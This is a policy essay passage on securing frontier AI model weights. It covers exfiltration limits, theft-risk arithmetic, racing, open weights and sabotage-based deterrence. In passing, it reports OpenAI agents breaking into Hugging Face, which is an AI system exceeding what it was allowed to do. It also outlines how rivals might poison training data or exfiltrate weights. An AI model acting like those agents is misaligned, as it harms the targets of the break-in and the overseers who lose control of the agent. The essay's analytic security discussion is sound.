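Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, agrees in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that companies can't afford to protect everything against everybody. He proposes that they protect less and focus on things like weights, which are easier to secure because they are enormous and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. Customers and nearly all researchers need only a model's answers. A company could therefore keep the weights in a highly secure system and let questions and answers pass through a narrow, closely monitored channel.

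How tightly outgoing data can be limited depends on how many people use the model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter is stored in two bytes. The table shows, for various speed limits, how long a thief would need to send out that much data and how many people could read the model's text nonstop. It assumes that people read 240 words a minute and that a word takes six characters.

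| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | People reading at once |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 4,000 |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 400,000 |
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | 40 million |

A thief would probably use only a small part of the connection, to avoid being noticed. If the thief used 1% of the allowed speed, the theft would take 63 years under the slowest limit and a little over two days under the fastest. So Brundage's argument is very strong for a model that only a company's own staff use, and much weaker for a popular chatbot, where somebody would also have to check what was going out. This may be partly why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about speed limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

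Brundage also points out that security sometimes succeeds. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and blown up New York, even though armies have to keep their weapons ready to use. The private keys that protect internet commerce would be worth billions to a thief, but companies routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them.

Model weights differ from both warheads and internet keys. A stolen warhead would be missing from its place, whereas a file can be copied without removing the original. An internet key can sit in a small device that does one simple job, while a frontier model needs a large data center. However, weights are harder to steal by memory, since a spy could memorize a key but not a terabyte. The history of the bomb also supports Brundage's decision to protect only some things. Ladish and Heim cite the Manhattan Project as a security failure because its secrets got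 out. The weapons have been much easier to guard because they are bulky and few people need to handle them.

He wants to make stealing a model cost much more than building one. This sounds sensible, but I doubt it is enough against a state.

A country that can't buy enough advanced chips can't build a rival model at any price, so theft may be its only option. RAND adds that a state that has already paid for its hacking tools can attack another target for far less than the tools cost.

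Finally, he argues that companies don't have to pay for all this alone. Governments could fund the research, and companies could share designs that work. He would start with *confidential computing*, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but it isn't finished, and new hardware features take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended partly on the computer around them, and that chip makers didn't claim to stop physical attacks.

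Sharing the cost would also ease the competitive problem, since no company wants to be the only one slowing down. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts what mattered most. A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, and partnerships between government and companies came sixth. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from the advice. But Ladish reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. He thought companies had enough reason of their own to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4, but not SL5.

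Brundage makes the stronger case on whether to try to protect weights. The pessimists show that perfect security is out of reach, but he isn't asking for it. They are right about the present, though, because his vault depends on hardware and buildings that don't exist yet, and the people trying to create them don't expect to be ready before 2028.

### What a locked vault can't stop

Even perfect protection of the weights wouldn't stop distillation. Brundage thinks that people sometimes exaggerate how much a rival gains from distillation, and that some attackers will still want the real weights.

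Protecting a model's weights wouldn't stop rivals from building their own models, perhaps with stolen ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that the methods behind a model are scattered through code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of them away. Researchers can also take these methods with them when they change jobs. Brundage suspects it would cost too much to protect most of these secrets, but a rival who learns them still needs the chips to use them.

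A rival with enough chips will eventually catch up without stealing anything. If Chinese companies are about seven months behind, preventing the theft of today's best American model protects about seven months of advantage. Protection would matter much more if the model were unreleased and further ahead, or if the rival couldn't get the chips to train its own.

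## Is protecting models worthwhile if no holder is safer than another?

Even imperfect security stops some thieves and slows others. Even if premise one is true and a thief would be no more dangerous than the developer, security still reduces the number of holders and delays the next one. How much this helps depends mostly on whether different holders would cause disasters for separate reasons or for the same reason.

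### The arithmetic of theft

Suppose each holder of a model has a 10% chance, an invented figure, of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. With one holder, the risk of catastrophe is 10%. With two, the chance that both avoid catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the risk is 19%. With five, the risk is 41%.

If every holder would fail for the same reason, such as a hidden fault in the model, the risk is 10% however many holders there are, because either every copy has the fault or none does.

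Suppose one developer has the model and a spy has a 50% chance of stealing it. Better security would cut that chance to 20%. The table shows the total risk of catastrophe before and after the improvement.

| Assumption | 50% chance of theft | 20% chance of theft | Saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal holders, separate causes | 14.5% | 11.8% | 2.7 points |
| Thief's own risk is 30%, separate causes | 23.5% | 15.4% | 8.1 points |
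| Thief's own risk is 30%, and the thief fails whenever the developer would | 20% | 14% | 6 points |
| Equal holders, one shared cause | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

In the top row, theft would add 9 percentage points to the risk if it were certain to happen, because the thief's 10% risk applies only in the 90% of cases where the developer hasn't already caused a catastrophe. A 50% chance of theft adds 4.5 points, and a 20% chance adds 1.8.

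Even if no holder is safer than another, protecting models may still be worthwhile. Anyone who dismisses security also has to assume that all the holders would fail together.

That assumption fits misuse poorly. A criminal gang and a government have different aims and targets, so one might do something terrible while the other didn't. A thief would also run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, so the 30% rows are more realistic than the equal ones.

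Misalignment is closer to the bottom row, especially just after a theft, because the stolen copy has the same weights and so the same faults. Two companies that train separate models are less likely to share a fault than a company and its thief. But the bottom row's zero is still a little too low for misalignment. Suppose the developer has a 50% chance of finding and fixing the fault before it does any harm, which cuts the developer's own risk from 10% to 5%. The thief's copy doesn't get the fix, so its risk stays at 10%. Cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 20% then lowers the total risk by 1.5 percentage points.

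Being more worried about AI doesn't always strengthen the case for security. If each holder independently had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second holder would raise the total risk by only 9 percentage points, because the first would probably cause one anyway. The increase is also 9 points if each has a 10% chance, and it is largest, at 25 points, if each has a 50% chance.

Security also gives defenders time, which the table leaves out. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have the model fix 100 of them a month. A gang that steals the model on the first day can attack all 1,000, while one that has to wait seven months for an equally good open model will find 300 left. The gang is just as malicious after seven months, so the benefit doesn't depend on one holder being better than another, though it does depend on defenders using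 the time.

### If the model leaks, does anything else matter?

The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argues that if the leading lab can't keep critical models from leaking to careless actors, almost nothing else matters. Many safety methods depend on how the holder runs a model, and a thief can skip them. For a stolen model to be safe, the developer would have to make it stay safe even when the thief tries to undo its training, which is much harder than making a model that is safe under the developer's own supervision.

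Aschenbrenner made nearly the same claim in *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, because he wants America to win. He wrote that all the money and effort America put into AI would be wasted if China could steal the weights or the key algorithmic secrets.

"Almost nothing else matters" is too strong, because other problems could each be enough for disaster. Suppose things go well only if the model doesn't leak and the developer has also aligned it, and that each has a 50% chance. The chance of a good outcome is then 25%, and raising either figure to 80% would bring it to 40%. If a leak were certain, alignment work would achieve nothing, as Stein-Perlman's argument implies. But an alignment researcher could make the same claim about alignment, since security would achieve nothing if misalignment were certain.

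The theft of a model might not be disastrous. The thief needs chips to run the model on a large scale, and a developer with far more chips might use its own AI systems to defend against the thief's, as long as its safety measures didn't slow it down much and defense wasn't much harder than attack. This defense is more likely to work against hacking than against biological weapons, because a thief might need only a recipe, which the model could produce with little computing power.

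People who accept premise one have another reason to doubt Stein-Perlman. They expect every likely developer to build more powerful AI about as fast as it can, so they count the original developer among the careless actors. They don't think the danger begins with a leak, though they may still want to prevent one because it adds another chance of disaster.

### Could better security speed up the race?

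Peter Jordan, in *Hot Take*, imagines two extremes. If anybody could steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one, and only a rich group doing it as philanthropy would build AGI. If nobody could ever steal a model, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate the others, so everyone would have a huge incentive to get there first. Each improvement in security might therefore make racing a little more attractive.

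Jordan noticed that the facts don't fit this very well. Governments could almost certainly steal models from the biggest labs, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round to build AGI. Jordan found this puzzling, but a company can make plenty of money from a model that a foreign spy agency has copied, since the agency probably won't offer it to the company's customers. Investors also don't need the company's lead to be permanent. Weak security might do more to discourage governments, which care about military advantage, but there isn't much evidence that it has slowed anyone down.

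Theft can also speed up a race, because a leader that has just lost most of its lead may not dare to spend time on safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes an episode in the fictional scenario *AI 2027* in which a foreign power gets the weights of a model called Agent-2, and the leak sets off a sprint to copy and scale up the system.

One argument against protecting models is that a government that can't see its rival's best model may assume the worst and hurry, much as a country that doesn't know how many missiles its enemy has may build too many of its own. If each government could steal the other's models, both would know how far ahead or behind they were. But a stolen model can also be used to build the next one, whereas counting a rival's missiles doesn't give anyone the missiles. Inspections or supervised tests could provide the same information without handing over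 the weights, though the hard part would be proving to the inspectors that they were seeing the best model.

In the invented example, with equally safe holders and separate causes of failure, cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 20% stops being worthwhile if haste raises the developer's own risk from 10% to about 12.8%. If the thief's risk is 30%, the developer's would have to rise to about 18.6%. But if all holders would fail from one shared cause, any increase in that risk makes security a net loss, unless the developer uses the time gained to find a fix. The racing objection is therefore serious for someone who accepts premise one and mainly fears misalignment, but much less so for someone who fears misuse, as Jordan also says.

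### Researchers and rulers

Strict security shuts out some safety researchers. They learn a lot by experimenting on the most capable models, often by training them in odd ways and seeing what happens. Under tight security they would wait longer for permission, have fewer colleagues to consult and perhaps lose the use of the best AI assistants. Interpretability could suffer most because researchers collect large amounts of data about a model's internal activity, and that data might reveal something about the weights. These limits could prevent a company from learning how dangerous its own model is.

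Brundage accepts that security has drawbacks of this kind. But under his plan to secure the weights, researchers could still query a model and even retrain it, as some companies already let customers do. He would like governments and philanthropists to pay for well-documented software that any company could use for this, so that each doesn't have to build its own. A company could also apply strict security only to its few most sensitive models.

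His answer works well for researchers who study how models behave. Those who study models' internals would probably have to work inside the secure system and take out only the results, which would be slower.

Security also protects the power of whoever already has the model. The coups that Davidson and his colleagues describe would be easier if a few executives or officials had an AI that nobody else could copy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a single holder has a 20% chance of using its system to dominate everyone else, and that a second holder strong enough to resist would cut this to 10%. If the second holder also added 9 points of catastrophe risk, as in the arithmetic above, the two effects would nearly cancel. Someone who worried mainly about domination could reasonably want two holders.

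Theft is a poor way to choose a second holder, because it gives the model to whoever is best at stealing. For a well-guarded model, that means a powerful intelligence service. The wider access that Davidson and his colleagues recommend would spread power more sensibly. Security can also limit the holder's own power, if the company requires several people to approve any use of the weights and doesn't exempt the chief executive.

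### The case for open weights

A company that grants access can take it away, as Fable 5's customers found out in June, but nobody can take an open-weight model away from a person who has downloaded it. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that if AI becomes central to the future, open weights could be the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

Many customers have more ordinary reasons for choosing Chinese open-weight models. These models are 60% to 90% cheaper than closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, Chinese models handled 1.2% of the text from American firms in December 2024 and 58% in July 2026. Foreign governments like being able to keep their data at home and avoid depending on a supplier in another country.

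*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), an open letter backed by companies including Nvidia and Microsoft, also argues for open models on safety grounds. It argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that open models let many more people look for faults and develop safeguards. Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development*, eventually including OpenAI but not Anthropic.

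The point about outside scrutiny is sound, because CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it without Z.ai's permission, which it can't do with a closed American model. The signatories also admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them.

Their argument that defenders need powerful models was illustrated that same month, when Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used the model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, which would usually take days. Running GLM-5.2 on its own computers also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in the log, from leaving the company.

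CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue as concluding that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. The company's own report is more cautious. It says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

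The case is also weaker as an argument against protecting weights, because the filters were what hindered Hugging Face. OpenAI could guard its weights perfectly and still let security teams ask its models anything. It added Hugging Face to its "trusted access" program, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models, only after the attack. Defenders need approval before an attack, and small, little-known organizations are likely to be approved last.

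Nvidia responded by setting up an alliance with 36 other companies to share open models, data and defensive tools, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Sharing these could help the people whom approval systems miss, but attackers can download the open models too.

Whether that matters depends on what the model can do. In a statement replying to the open letter, Amodei wrote that Anthropic has never asked for a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he doubts that giving everybody powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and biology worries him most. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending a population against it would take years even if everything went well, far longer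 than it can take to fix a software flaw.

Both sides have money at stake. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* points out that open models create more customers for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models. The Trump administration says it strongly supports open weights.

Alexander thinks governments can wait even when the risk is biological weapons. He notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he thinks the first few deaths would frighten governments into a ban. He admits that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning, because attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast. For a takeover by AI, he relies on closed models being about six months ahead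 of open ones. If the closed models were aligned, they could warn people about the danger from open models and help them prepare.

A ban imposed after the first attack comes too late for models that people have already downloaded. It can stop the next release, but the model that helped with the attack will still be on thousands of computers. Waiting is reasonable if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, but too risky if the next model could help with an enormous attack when the last could help only with a small one.

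The calculation for theft also applies to publishing a model, but with far more holders. If 1,000 people downloaded a model and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. If the model couldn't help anyone cause a catastrophe, a million more downloads would add no risk. So a developer can support publishing most models and still want to keep a few private. Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says this would work only if China took part, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons.

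### Stopping terrorists while leaving room for spies

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous models from terrorists without putting them beyond a superpower's reach. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks and his colleagues treat advanced AI somewhat like nuclear material. They want governments and companies to keep the weights of dangerous models, and the most advanced chips, away from rogue actors, because nobody can reliably deter a terrorist who doesn't mind dying. States have more to lose, so they rely on deterrence between states, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. If one state seemed about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, so no state should expect to win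 by racing.

A rival would start with espionage to find out what to attack. It could then bribe or blackmail employees to tamper with the weights or training data, or have hackers quietly spoil training so that the finished model performed poorly. If secret methods failed, it could attack data centers openly, and in the worst case threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't think a state could prevent all this. Data centers above ground have no defense against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars and make it very hard to add more chips later.

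There is a good case for concentrating on the weaker thieves, because stopping them is cheaper and can bring most of the reduction in risk. Suppose four criminal groups and a superpower's spies each have a 50% chance of stealing a model, and anyone who holds it, including the developer, carries an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 30%. Security that stops only the criminal groups reduces it to 14.5%, and stopping the spies as well reduces it to 10%.

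The two aims conflict when a company considers protecting its weights against the spies too. Hendrycks and his colleagues advise against security that could keep out a superpower, because a rival that couldn't spy on a project or quietly sabotage it might use force. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also warns that if espionage is impossible, a project to build superintelligence may provoke military intervention. Amodei would find this advice hard to accept. He most fears that an authoritarian government will get more powerful AI than America's, and leaving the weights within reach of Chinese spies would make that easier. A state that stole a model might also guard its copy badly, letting terrorists steal it.

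But a rival can discover or sabotage a model without copying it. *The Manhattan Trap* lists electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activities among the things that could reveal an American project to China. A limit on outgoing data would do little to stop a saboteur, who may only need to get some bad training data in. In principle, then, a company could lock up its weights without making its rivals desperate. However, a corrupt employee or an undiscovered flaw could help both thieves and saboteurs, so removing such weaknesses to prevent theft would also make sabotage harder.

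Deterrence by sabotage has problems even if the weights are perfectly secure. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that sabotage would only delay a project temporarily and could escalate. Rendall and colleagues aren't sure that cyberattacks would work, and point out that an attack on data centers would be an attack by one nuclear power on another. Sabotage could also increase the risk of misalignment, because someone who secretly corrupts a model's training to make it less capable could make it dangerous instead.

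None of this is a reason to leave models open to criminals. Most companies can do a lot more to keep out gangs and terrorists before they have to decide whether to keep out a superpower's spies.
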